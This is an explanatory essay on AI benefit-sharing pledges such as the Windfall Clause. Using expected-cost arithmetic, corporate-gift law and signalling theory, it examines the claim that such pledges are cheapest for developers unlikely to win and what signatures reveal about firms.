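# Why AI benefit-sharing pledges are cheapest for developers unlikely to win

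## What are AI benefit-sharing pledges, and why might only weak firms sign them?

An AI benefit-sharing pledge is an AI developer's promise to give part of its future gains from the technology to people other than its owners. Advocates of these pledges think advanced AI could make a handful of companies extraordinarily rich, perhaps while putting many people out of work. They want to establish a public claim on that wealth before anyone knows which companies will have it.

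For years, mainly academics discussed AI benefit-sharing, but by October 2026 it was business news. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both outlining ways to share their wealth as they prepared to go public. The companies had not yet decided how the schemes would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

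Critics distrust such promises because a pledge that falls due only on enormous success costs little to a company that expects to fail and a great deal to one that expects to succeed. Most of the companies that sign may therefore be ones that will never have to pay. The strength of this objection depends on exactly what a company promises. The most fully worked-out pledge is a contract known as the Windfall Clause.

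### The Windfall Clause

The *Windfall Clause* entry in the wiki of the EA Forum, an online forum for the effective altruism movement, credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagined a firm that would pay out its profits in the ordinary way up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and share everything above it among all of humanity. Low cost was a selling point from the beginning. Bostrom thought a firm could adopt the rule at almost no cost because any given firm was extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling, and managers and investors ordinarily ignore such remote possibilities.

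Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the suggestion but did not pursue it for a while because they were unsure whether company directors may legally promise to give away their shareholders' money. Cullen O'Keefe studied that question as an intern there in 2018 and concluded that they may, as he recalled in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020). O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues then proposed in a short conference paper, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), that AI firms commit themselves before any one of them has a serious prospect of extreme profits. The full version came a year later.

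The longer report, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), suggests counting a profit as a windfall when it reaches 1% of gross world product in a year. Gross world product is the total value of what the world economy produces annually, and 1% of it is now more than a trillion dollars. The report uses a share of the world economy instead of a fixed sum because AI might itself speed up growth, and a profit that looks enormous now could look modest in a much larger economy.

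A signatory's payment is calculated like a progressive income tax, with each higher rate applying only to profit above its threshold. The first two columns below give the paper's illustrative brackets, and the third is calculated from them.

| Slice of annual profit, as a share of gross world product | Rate owed on that slice | Share of all profit owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
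| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | about 18% |
| Above 10% | 50% | about 47% |

In the paper's example, a firm earns a profit equal to 2% of gross world product. It owes nothing on profit up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of the profit between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of the profit above 1%. The total is 0.209% of gross world product, or roughly a tenth of the firm's profit.

These are very high thresholds. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, that would have owed anything on its 2018 profits, and they found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06% of gross world product and would have owed nothing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, estimates that even the most profitable company is several hundred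 billion dollars short of the 1% threshold.

The small charge in the second bracket is meant to get signatories used to paying while the sums are still small. It roughly matches what a typical large American company already gives to charity. Early payments would also make it harder for a firm to argue later that it had never meant the promise seriously. But they hardly change the cost of signing. Even a firm that is very successful by ordinary standards gives up less than 1% of its profit, and almost all of the cost falls on profits larger than any company has ever made.

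### What a company can promise, and when it has to pay

Under a pledge like the Windfall Clause, the share a company owes rises with its profit, and it pays only in years when profit is high enough. O'Keefe and colleagues would write the contract to bind the company's parent and subsidiaries as well as the company itself, since a firm could otherwise book its profits under another name. The other party is a "distributor", a body that receives the money, spends it for the public, and could sue a signatory that refused to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would enforce the promise even if the distributor had given nothing in return, because those courts have traditionally favoured pledges to charity.

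A company has some control over the profit it reports, so it can stay under a profit threshold by spending more or moving money around. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he was therefore coming to prefer a trigger based on the company's stock-market value, which managers have much less reason to hold down. But a highly valued company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

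A cap on investors' returns limits each investor's earnings to some multiple of the original stake, and anything beyond that goes to a charitable purpose. Nothing is due until investors reach the cap, which can take a very long time if the multiple is high. OpenAI's early for-profit arm set it at a hundred times the stake for its first investors. The cap binds the investors, who accept it as a condition of investing. Payments can fall due at profits far below 1% of gross world product, because the cap depends on the amount invested and not on the size of the world economy.

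A company can also set aside a fixed block of its shares, which immediately dilutes existing shareholders' stakes whether or not the company goes on to win. When Google went public in 2004, it promised about 1% of its equity and profits to its charitable work, and it kept that promise the following year. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that will hold 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add a further 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline, but it doesn't have to, so this part is a much weaker commitment. The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares do not pass to an independent charity.

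Finally, founders sometimes make personal promises about their own fortunes. These apply only to the founders themselves, not to the company or its other shareholders. Entrepreneurs who join Founders Pledge take on a legal obligation to give away a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. Billionaires who join the Giving Pledge promise to give away more than half their wealth, but the promise isn't legally binding.

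Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that the seven held about $99 billion in stock and that the company's own filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. Four weeks later, Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the pledge at $112 billion. The pledge was still 80%, but the share price had risen.

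### The argument in three claims

Suppose several AI developers receive the same Windfall Clause to sign. Some of them, the leaders, have a relatively good chance of earning a windfall one day. The others, the laggards, have a poor one. Every signatory would owe the same amount on the same profit, but on the day of signing the promise does not cost them the same. The critics' argument builds on that difference in three steps, each of which needs its own test:

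1. The expected cost of a pledge rises with the signatory's chance of winning. (Expected cost means what the pledge would cost if it fell due, multiplied by the chance that it does, and discounted for the wait.)
2. The firms that sign will therefore tend to be laggards, or firms that have built their name on safety.
3. Outsiders will therefore learn little from a list of signatories about who will share a windfall if one comes.

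Pledges cost least for firms unlikely to win, and this is close to plain arithmetic. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, O'Keefe used himself as an example, saying he would happily promise 75% of his first trillion dollars to charity, and he made the promise on the spot. The claim applies much more strongly to some forms of pledge than to others. A lagging firm that gives away 5% of its shares gives up 5% of its value even if it becomes only a moderately successful business. If it signs a Windfall Clause instead, it gives up money only if its profits cross a threshold it hardly expects to reach. A higher threshold makes the clause more attractive to such a firm.

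The cost of signing doesn't by itself predict who will sign. Economists call it adverse selection when an offer attracts mainly the parties from whom the other side gains least. The standard example is health insurance, which appeals most to people who expect to be ill. If firms differed only in what the promise costs them, a Windfall Clause would likewise appeal most to the firms least likely to win. But firms may also differ in what they gain by signing. A leader has more to fear from an angry public or a hostile legislature than a laggard does, and it may have more to gain from reassuring them. If the benefits of signing rise as fast as the costs, leaders will sign too.

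Safety-branded firms may sign because their founders believe in sharing, or because their staff and customers expect it, and neither reason has much to do with their odds of winning. O'Keefe described this kind of sorting when he asked listeners to imagine that all the "nice" firms sign and the less nice ones stay out. Critics sometimes confuse safety-branded firms with weak ones, whose signatures are worth little because they will probably never owe anything. But a safety-branded firm may be weak or strong, and if it wins, its signature is the one the public would want.

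If only laggards sign, the public is promised a share of money that will probably never exist, while the company most likely to win owes nothing. A list of signatories could also mislead readers into thinking the problem was in hand. This assumes that today's laggards stay behind, but in a fast-moving industry a company can go from laggard to leader in a few years. A promise it made cheaply early on could then become very expensive, provided it still binds.

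### What the authors of the clause conceded

O'Keefe and colleagues, who designed the clause, list in their 2020 report the objection that no firm with a realistic chance of earning a windfall would sign. They reply that there could be immense pressure to tax or seize the profits of a winner that had not signed, so the clause might only replace a cost the firm would bear anyway, while earning it some goodwill. They add that goodwill from staff and the public begins at signing, while the payments lie far in the future, so signing would be worthwhile even if the goodwill and the payments were equal in size.

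They say this reply is a prediction that could be wrong, and grant that the objection has a point. Once a firm has a clear prospect of a windfall, the clause becomes more expensive for it, so it is less likely to sign. "The clock is ticking," they write. When the Future of Life Institute interviewer put the same objection to O'Keefe, he said it might well be true, and that if so, there was probably not much he and his colleagues could do about it.

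O'Keefe and colleagues make their plainest admission while answering a different worry. Some early readers feared that signing would make a company look boastful, as though it expected to become enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that signing suggests the opposite. Because managers have a duty to their shareholders, a firm's willingness to sign ought to be "negatively correlated" with its chance of earning a windfall in the near future, so a signature is evidence that the firm does not expect one soon. This is a good defence against the charge of boasting, but it also grants most of what the critics say about who will sign. It is based on reasoning about how managers ought to behave, not on a record of actual signatories.

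The law may also make leading developers less likely to sign. Courts in Delaware, where a large share of major American companies are incorporated, judge a corporate gift by what the directors could reasonably have believed when they agreed to it. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore argue that directors can legally sign a pledge because its expected cost at the time is so low, however large the eventual bill. This argument is weaker for a company close to success, and in an appendix they allow for an exception when windfall profits are imminent. A company in that position might want to sign, only for its own lawyers to advise against it. The obstacle is probably lower for a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

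One variant in the report would ask less of the firms most likely to win. If a leader is ten times as likely as a laggard to owe the money, a pledge one tenth the size would give the leader about the same expected cost, so it would have no more reason than the laggard to refuse. The idea gets only a few lines in the report. Someone would have to estimate each firm's chances of winning, and every firm that wanted a lighter obligation would have a motive to exaggerate its own. The public would also collect the smallest share from the company most likely to have a windfall to divide.

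## What does the same pledge cost a likely winner and an unlikely one?

A short formula gives the expected cost of a pledge. Call the chance of winning p. Call the present cost C, meaning the value today of all the payments the firm would make after a win. The formula is then:

Expected cost = p × C

A windfall could vary in size and timing, so a careful firm would do this calculation for each possibility and add up the results, as O'Keefe and colleagues note. One scenario is enough to show how much the answer differs between firms.

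### The 2060 example

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. (All sums in this example are in 2010 dollars.) Under the clause's brackets, the firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion of profit, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488 billion. For simplicity, they assume the firm would owe this much every year forever.

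A bill due in 2060 costs a firm in 2019 much less than one due at once, because the firm can invest the money in the meantime. O'Keefe and colleagues take 10% off for each year of waiting, roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms. At that rate, a dollar due in 41 years is worth about 1.3 cents today, so the first payment of $488 billion is worth only $6.5 billion. Each later payment is worth a tenth less than the one before, and the endless series adds up to $64.9 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a 1% chance of winning optimistic for a firm in 2019, and at those odds the pledge has an expected cost of $649 million.

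The paper compares the pledge's $649 million cost with the giving of 2015's largest corporate donor, the drug company Gilead Sciences, which donated about $414 million in the same 2010 dollars. Signing would cost only about 60% more. The pledge is even cheaper than this suggests, because the $649 million covers every payment the firm would ever make, while Gilead's $414 million covers one year.

The result depends heavily on how the firm discounts the future. O'Keefe and colleagues multiply by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The more usual method is to divide by 1.1, which makes a dollar due next year worth 90.9 cents instead of 90. Over 41 years, that small difference raises the present cost from $64.9 billion to about $108 billion, and the 1% firm's expected cost from $649 million to $1.08 billion. Lowering the discount rate to 5% a year has a much bigger effect, raising the present cost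 to about $1.4 trillion and the 1% firm's expected cost to nearly $14 billion. As long as two firms use the same rate and expect to pay at the same time, the ratio between their costs stays the same, so a firm with a 30% chance of winning always bears thirty times the cost of a firm with a 1% chance.

That 30% firm's expected cost is $19.5 billion under the original method, about 47 times Gilead's gift. A firm that is already ahead may start paying before 2060. The table shows the expected cost if payments start in 10 years instead of 41, with everything else the same.

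| When payments start | Present cost if the firm wins | Expected cost at a 1% chance | Expected cost at a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 41 years | $64.9 billion | $649 million | $19.5 billion |
| In 10 years | $1.7 trillion | $17 billion | $511 billion |

Bringing the payments forward by 31 years multiplies the cost by 26, so timing matters almost as much as the odds of winning. A firm with a 1% chance of winning that expects the windfall in 10 years faces nearly the same expected cost as a firm with a 30% chance that expects it in 41. In practice, a firm that is well ahead is probably both more likely to win and likely to win sooner. A firm with a 30% chance of paying in 10 years faces an expected cost nearly 800 times that of a firm with a 1% chance of paying in 41.

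O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a pledge can cost the signatory little and still be worth a lot to the public, because shareholders discount the distant future steeply and the public shouldn't. Extreme concentrations of wealth and power could do lasting harm, and the harm is about as bad whether it begins in ten years or in forty. This is a reasonable argument about the delay, but the 1% firm's pledge is also cheap because the payments will probably never come. Even if the public doesn't discount for the wait, it has only a 1% chance of being paid.

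### Two firms that would owe something now

Oil companies are no longer the only ones that earn enough to owe the clause's lowest charge, which is 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product. World output was about $118.2 trillion in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), so the charge for that year would begin at about $118 billion of profit. The technology news site Verdict gives the 2025 net income of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as $132.2 billion, so Alphabet would have owed roughly $140 million.

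Apple has also narrowly passed the clause's threshold. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart based on the IMF's October forecasts, puts world output for 2026 at a little over $128 trillion. Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026) puts Apple's profit at $132.18 billion for the fiscal year that ended in September, so Apple would owe around $40 million. Both bills would be somewhat higher, because the clause counts profit before income tax and these figures are after tax.

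So at least two technology companies would start paying as soon as they signed. Alphabet would pay only about 0.1% of its profit a year. But if that amount stayed the same forever, the payments would have a present value of about $1.4 billion under the 0.9 method, which is more than the long shot's entire expected cost in the 2060 example, even after adjusting for inflation. The charge also has little to do with AI, since Apple would owe it mainly because it sells so many phones. A small laboratory with no profits would owe nothing until it became one of the most profitable companies in the world.

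The large payments are still far off, since a windfall would take almost ten times the profit that either company makes.

### When it pays to sign

A firm that cares only about its shareholders' money should sign if the benefit of signing, B, is greater than the expected cost:

Sign if B > p × C

The benefit of signing, B, might be goodwill, easier recruiting or gentler treatment by politicians. C is what the firm would owe under the pledge if it won. The firm should sign if its chance of winning is below B ÷ C, and refuse if it is above.

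Suppose signing is worth $1 billion to every firm. If payments would start in 41 years, signing is worthwhile only for firms with less than a 1.5% chance of winning. A firm with a 1% chance signs, because its expected cost is $649 million. A firm with a 30% chance refuses, because its expected cost is $19.5 billion. On these assumptions, the critics' argument in its simplest form is correct.

If payments would start in 10 years, the cut-off falls to 0.06%, or about one chance in 1,700, so even the firm with a 1% chance of winning would refuse to sign. When a windfall is close, signing is worthwhile only for firms that are very far behind. The list of signatories is then likely to be nearly empty, perhaps with a few firms that hardly compete in advanced AI, rather than made up of laggards as critics usually describe it.

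The rule also gives the benefit a likely winner would need from signing. If the windfall is 41 years away, the 30% firm needs more than $19.5 billion. If it is ten years away, the firm needs more than $511 billion, and goodwill alone seems unlikely to be worth that much.

### Cost as a share of what the firm is worth

A cost of $19.5 billion is easier to bear for a company worth $3 trillion than for one worth $30 billion. The two firms' costs can be equal as a share of each firm's value, even if they differ in dollars.

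If two firms do nothing except try to build advanced AI, their whole value lies in the chance of a windfall. In the 2060 example, the pledge takes $488 billion out of every $5 trillion, or 9.8%. It therefore costs each firm 9.8% of its value, whether the firm's chance of winning is 30% or 1%. The pledge costs the less likely winner fewer dollars only because that firm is worth less.

A difference appears once the firms also have ordinary businesses, such as advertising or cloud computing, whose profits the pledge does not cover. The table below uses the 0.9 method and the 41-year wait, under which a guaranteed windfall would be worth $665 billion today before the pledge. Each firm's prospect is worth that sum multiplied by its chance of winning.

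| Chance of winning | Value of ordinary business | Value of windfall prospect | Expected cost of pledge | Share of firm's value given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | $6.7 billion | $0.65 billion | 9.8% |
| 30% | None | $200 billion | $19.5 billion | 9.8% |
| 1% | $100 billion | $6.7 billion | $0.65 billion | 0.6% |
| 30% | $100 billion | $200 billion | $19.5 billion | 6.5% |
| 30% | $3 trillion | $200 billion | $19.5 billion | 0.6% |

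If each firm's ordinary business is worth $100 billion, the leader gives up about eleven times as large a share of its value as the laggard does. But if the leader's ordinary business is also thirty times as large, the shares are the same again. The share depends on how much of a firm's value comes from its chance of a windfall. A young laboratory with poor odds and almost no revenue could therefore give up a larger share of its value than a large company with good odds and a profitable search engine.

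This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that pledges are cheapest for developers unlikely to win. A board deciding whether to sign weighs the benefit in dollars against the cost in dollars, and the pledge still costs the leader more dollars. The percentage cost matters more to an investor choosing between companies, because a 9.8% reduction in value takes the same amount from a $1 million investment in either firm.

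Another defence of the clause, from O'Keefe and colleagues, is that signing would hardly weaken a firm's incentive to innovate, because windfall profits are so unlikely that they make up very little of its present value. In the same table, this is true of the laggard with a $100 billion business, which gets only 6% of its value from the windfall, but not of the leader with the same ordinary business, which gets two thirds. For the leader, a 20% charge on every extra dollar would make some otherwise worthwhile projects not worth funding. The formula leaves this loss out, so it probably understates what the pledge costs a likely winner.

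### Benefits that grow with the lead

The signing rule used the same $1 billion benefit for every firm, but the real benefit probably varies. Newspapers, legislators and prospective staff give far more attention to a promise from a famous company than to one from an unknown one. If the benefit of signing grows with the chance of winning, the comparison depends on which grows faster.

If the benefit of signing is proportional to a firm's chance of winning, so that a firm with thirty times the chance gets thirty times the benefit, the odds don't affect the decision, and signing is worthwhile either for every firm or for none. If the benefit grows more slowly than the chance, laggards sign and leaders stay out, as the critics expect. If it grows faster, leaders sign and laggards stay out.

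Suppose signing is worth $500 million to a firm with a 1% chance of winning and $25 billion to a firm with a 30% chance. The leader's benefit is fifty times as large, but its expected cost is only thirty times as large. With payments 41 years away, the laggard refuses to sign because its expected cost is $649 million, while the leader signs because its expected cost is $19.5 billion. The leader's $25 billion benefit is less than 1% of the value of a $3 trillion company. With payments ten years away, the leader would need a benefit about twenty times as large to justify signing.

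One of the benefits that O'Keefe and colleagues describe, protection from special taxes or expropriation after a win, is proportional to the chance of winning. It is worth thirty times as much to the 30% firm as to the 1% firm. If signing would spare a winner half of what the pledge takes, the net cost would halve to $9.7 billion for the 30% firm and $325 million for the 1% firm. With the flat $1 billion benefit, the cut-off for signing would rise from a 1.5% chance of winning to about 3%, so more firms would sign. But the 30% firm's net cost would still be thirty times the 1% firm's. For this argument alone to persuade a firm with a 30% chance, signing would have to spare a winner taxes worth nearly as much as the whole pledge.

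The arithmetic can't settle how fast the benefit grows, and the critics can't simply assume that it is flat.

### What directors may lawfully sign

When shareholders challenge a corporate gift, Delaware courts usually defer to the directors under the business judgment rule. The rule protects directors' decisions if they are informed, have no personal stake, and honestly believe the decision is good for the company. Courts can uphold a gift even if the company's return is intangible or uncertain. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate gift.

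Delaware also requires gifts to be reasonable in size. Its courts look for guidance to the federal tax code, which lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income, but they don't treat that figure as a strict limit. In one case, shareholders challenged a company's gift towards a museum for its chief executive's art collection. The two sides disputed whether the gift came to 7% of the company's net income or more than 15%. The court found it reasonable without deciding which figure was right, and the state's supreme court agreed.

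A Windfall Clause payment could easily exceed that 10%. In their 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the expected cost at signing should count instead, and they compare the promise to a stock option, which gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Their example is the options Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the whole company was worth about $100 million. He could buy shares at six cents each, and he made more than $5.3 billion before tax when he used the options in 2012 and 2013. That would have been absurd pay for running a company of Facebook's size in 2005, but nobody judges the grant by what happened later.

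The comparison works well for a company with a distant chance of success, such as Facebook in 2005. By the time Zuckerberg bought his first 60 million shares in 2012, they were trading at about $34. If the board had granted him the same six-cent option that day, it would have given him about $2 billion. Similarly, directors who sign a Windfall Clause give away far more if their firm has already pulled ahead, even if the wording is the same.

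The defence weakens quickly as the chance of winning rises or the payments get closer. If the 10% guide is applied to the pledge's expected cost, the limit for a company with $100 billion of taxable income is $10 billion. With payments 41 years away, the company stays within that limit until its chance of winning reaches about 15%. With payments ten years away, it passes the limit at a chance of about 0.6%, and at a 30% chance the expected cost is $511 billion, or about five years' income.

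Judges don't have to calculate it this way. Congress wrote the 10% limit for gifts that a company makes within a single year, so a leading developer's lawyers might do better to base their argument on the year of payment. In the 2060 example, the firm pays 9.8% of its pre-tax profit, just under the limit. Under the clause's brackets, the payment doesn't pass 10% until profit reaches about 1.9% of gross world product. This argument works even if the firm is likely to win, but it fails for the very largest windfalls.

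The directors can also point to what the company gets in return. A pledge that costs $20 billion and brings in $25 billion of business is good for shareholders, and the business judgment rule gives directors wide latitude in estimating the $25 billion. The legal test is therefore similar to the signing rule, but with a generous margin for error. The directors with the weakest legal defence are mostly those whose company had little financial reason to sign.

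Directors of a public benefit corporation can also appeal to the public purpose in the company's charter. If that purpose is to make AI benefit humanity, a promise to share the gains serves it, and the directors needn't show that goodwill will repay the cost. This defence doesn't depend on the company being unlikely to win. But the directors must still give shareholders' interests some weight, so an expected cost of $511 billion would be harder to defend than one of $649 million.

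A public benefit corporation's charter makes it easier for a leading developer to sign a pledge but gives it no new reason to. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance shareholders' interests with the public's, so the public can't force the company to make a pledge. The charter also doesn't reduce what the company would have to pay under one. It mainly helps a company whose directors already want to sign and whose lawyers would otherwise advise against it.

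### Smaller pledges for likelier winners

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a likelier winner make a smaller pledge. This would close the gap in cost between likely and unlikely winners, but the public would receive less if the likelier winner won.

Suppose a leader has a 30% chance of winning, a laggard has a 1% chance, and either would earn the same windfall on the same date. For simplicity, this comparison counts only the 20% charge on profit above the windfall threshold. If the laggard pledges 20%, the leader would have the same expected cost by pledging one thirtieth as much, or 0.67%. That is lower than the clause's 1% charge on profit below the threshold, so unless that charge were also reduced, the leader would pay a lower rate above the threshold than below it.

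The next table shows how much the public could expect to receive, before anyone knows who will win, for every $100 of profit a winner would make above the threshold.

| Arrangement | Expected from the leader | Expected from the laggard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pledge 20% | $6.00 | $0.20 | $6.20 |
| Only the laggard signs, at 20% | None | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Leader pledges 0.67%, laggard 20% | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
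| Leader pledges 6.7%, laggard 20% | $2.00 | $0.20 | $2.20 |

Equalising the two firms' costs reduces what the public can expect by about 94% compared with both firms pledging 20%. But if the leader would never have signed at 20%, the realistic alternative is a pledge from the laggard alone. Adding the leader's smaller pledge then doubles the expected total from 20 cents to 40, a very small improvement for a scheme meant to share the largest fortune in history.

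Equal cost is also the wrong target if the leader gains more from signing, because the public would do better to ask each firm for the highest rate at which signing is still worthwhile. If signing is worth ten times as much to the leader as to the laggard, the leader can accept ten times the expected cost, or a rate of 6.7%. The expected total is then $2.20, about 35% of what two full pledges would raise. An organiser would need to know each firm's gain from signing as well as its odds, and firms would have an incentive to understate the gain.

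The laggard would benefit the most from exaggerating its odds. If it persuaded the organisers that its chance was 30% instead of 1%, its rate would fall from 20% to 0.67%, cutting its expected cost by 97%. A leader that exaggerated its chance from 30% to 60% would only halve its rate.

The remedy would also encourage firms to put off signing, even though the clause depends on their signing early. O'Keefe and colleagues would set the obligation according to a firm's position when it signs. A long shot that signs today takes on the full 20%, but if it waits and becomes the favourite, it can sign at 0.67%. It would miss some years of goodwill but avoid nearly all of the payments in the one case where they matter. Charging late signers a higher rate would encourage firms to sign sooner, but would make the pledge even more expensive for any firm already ahead.

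## What does signing tell outsiders about a firm?

A developer knows more than the public does about how likely it is to win and how willing it is to share. Outsiders see only whether it has signed, and have to infer both from that. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a survey of the work that won that year's Nobel prize in economics, traces adverse selection to this kind of gap in knowledge. Better-informed people can sometimes get around the problem by signalling, which means doing something visible and costly that reveals what they know.

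### When a costly act reveals something

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when signalling succeeds. In his example, an employer can't see how productive applicants are before hiring them. Some produce 2 units of value and others produce 1. Education doesn't change what they produce, but each unit of it costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, perhaps because the more productive applicants find studying easier.

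Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Qualifying raises pay by 1, but it costs the less productive applicants 1.5 and the more productive ones 0.75, so only the more productive ones qualify. The employer can now tell the two groups apart. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect. Everyone qualifies if the requirement is below 1, and nobody does if it is above 2.

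Education works as a signal here because it costs less for people who have the trait the employer wants. If it cost everyone the same, however much that was, all the applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Spence adds in a footnote that an act may signal one ability well and another not at all, because its cost may vary with only one of them.

His employers also correct mistaken beliefs about what education shows by hiring people and seeing how they perform. Nobody can check beliefs about a Windfall Clause's signatories this way until one of them earns a windfall, which could take decades. The clause's small early charges provide some evidence, but a firm that pays $140 million without complaint might still refuse to pay $488 billion.

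### Two reasons a pledge can be cheap

Poor odds aren't the only thing that makes a pledge cheap. It also costs less to a firm that wants to share, because the firm puts some value on the good its money would do. The cost formula can include both. If w is the value a firm puts on each dollar it gives away, then:

Net cost = (1 − w) × p × C

Suppose a willing firm values each donated dollar at 50 cents and an unwilling firm values it at nothing. With payments 41 years away, C is $64.9 billion. The net cost to a laggard with a 1% chance of winning is $325 million if it is willing and $649 million if it is not. The net cost to a leader with a 30% chance is $9.7 billion if it is willing and $19.5 billion if it is not.

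Signing costs a willing firm half as much as an unwilling firm with the same odds of winning, but it costs a leader thirty times as much as an equally willing laggard. It therefore costs an unwilling laggard a fifteenth of what it costs a willing leader. For the two costs to be equal, the leader would have to get about 97 cents of value from each dollar it gave away, and very few companies are that generous.

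The next table shows who would sign at different levels of benefit, assuming that a fifth of firms are leaders and that half the firms in each group are willing to share.

| Benefit of signing | Who signs | Signatories that are leaders | Signatories that are willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $325 million | Nobody | None | None |
| $325 million to $649 million | Willing laggards | 0% | 100% |
| $649 million to $9.7 billion | All laggards | 0% | 50% |
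| $9.7 billion to $19.5 billion | All laggards and willing leaders | 11% | 56% |
| Above $19.5 billion | Everyone | 20% | 50% |

If the reward for signing is small, only lagging firms that are willing to share will sign, and they will probably never pay. A larger reward also attracts lagging firms that are unwilling to share, so a signature shows only that a firm is behind. A leader's signature shows willingness only if the reward is between $9.7 billion and $19.5 billion. Above that, every firm signs and outsiders learn nothing. The public might be happy with that, since it would have a claim on whichever firm won.

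O'Keefe and colleagues say that the clause will earn goodwill only if people are convinced the signatory intends to honour it. If the public becomes more sceptical and the benefit of signing falls from $1 billion to $500 million, the unwilling laggards drop out. The remaining signatories are more sincere, but they still include no leader.

### An example with a thousand firms

Firms in the same group won't all make the same choice, because they differ in how they judge their odds, how patient they are and who runs them. A more realistic example gives each group a signing rate. The illustrative rates below apply to 1,000 imaginary developers, with the same shares of leaders and willing firms as before.

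| Type of firm | Number | Signing rate | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, willing to share | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Leader, unwilling | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Laggard, willing to share | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| Laggard, unwilling | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| All firms | 1,000 | 66.5% | 665 |

Before anyone signs, any firm has a 20% chance of being a leader. That chance falls to about 10% if the firm signs, since 65 of the 665 signatories are leaders, and rises to about 40% if it refuses, since 135 of the 335 firms that refuse are leaders. Outsiders therefore learn more about a firm's prospects from a refusal than from a signature.

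Signatories are somewhat more likely than other firms to be willing to share: 420 of them (63%) are willing, compared with 50% of all firms. If an outsider also knows that a signatory is a leader, the chance that it is willing rises to 92%, because 60 of the 65 leaders that signed are willing. For a laggard that signed, the chance is only 60%.

Outsiders can learn more about a firm's willingness from a leader's signature than from a laggard's. A willing leader is twelve times as likely to sign as an unwilling leader of the same strength, while the ratio among laggards is only one and a half. Signatures are also rarer among leaders, but rarity alone doesn't make them informative. If 5% of willing leaders and 5% of unwilling leaders signed, signatures would be very rare, but outsiders would learn nothing about willingness from them.

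The 63% figure depends heavily on how many unwilling laggards sign, because there are so many of them. If only 20% of them signed, 83% of signatories would be willing, and if 90% signed, about 54% would be. Neither change affects the 92% figure, which depends only on the leaders. It would fall to 67% if 30% of unwilling leaders signed instead of 5%.

In this industry, two thirds of developers have signed, but only about a third of the leaders have. If each leader is thirty times as likely to win as each laggard, the chance that the eventual winner is a signatory is 37.5%. An outsider estimating how much of a windfall the public has a claim on should weight each firm by its chance of winning rather than count signatories.

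Outsiders can usually tell something about which firms are ahead from sales, computing power and test results, and they can apply the 92% figure to a firm that is clearly a leader. A firm's willingness to share is much harder to observe. The two explanations for a signature are therefore hardest to separate when a firm is small or secretive.

Developers may also have capabilities that they haven't revealed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) presents a mathematical model of firms deciding whether to join such a clause. It leaves out the case in which each firm knows only its own capabilities, because a pledge would then also signal what the firm was hiding. A leader might sign to hide its lead, and a laggard might refuse so that it looks like a contender.

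### Cheap talk and cheap commitments

Critics sometimes dismiss benefit-sharing pledges as cheap talk. Economists use the term more narrowly, for messages that cost nothing, bind nobody and can't be verified (Farrell and Rabin, 1996, *Cheap Talk*).

Even messages of this kind can be informative. In one of their examples, a company is deciding whether to give an applicant named Sally a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be happier in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the company can ask her. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will say she is capable either way, and the company learns nothing from asking.

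Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for a statement about the speaker's plans. It is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. It is "self-committing" if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. If a friend says which restaurant she is going to because she wants company, her statement passes both tests.

A developer's bare statement that it will share its gains doesn't show that it intends to, because every developer would like the public to believe it, including those that plan to keep everything. Wolitzky (2024) gives the general result, in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, that talk carries no information if the speaker always wants the same response from the listener. Being believed also doesn't give the developer a reason to pay later.

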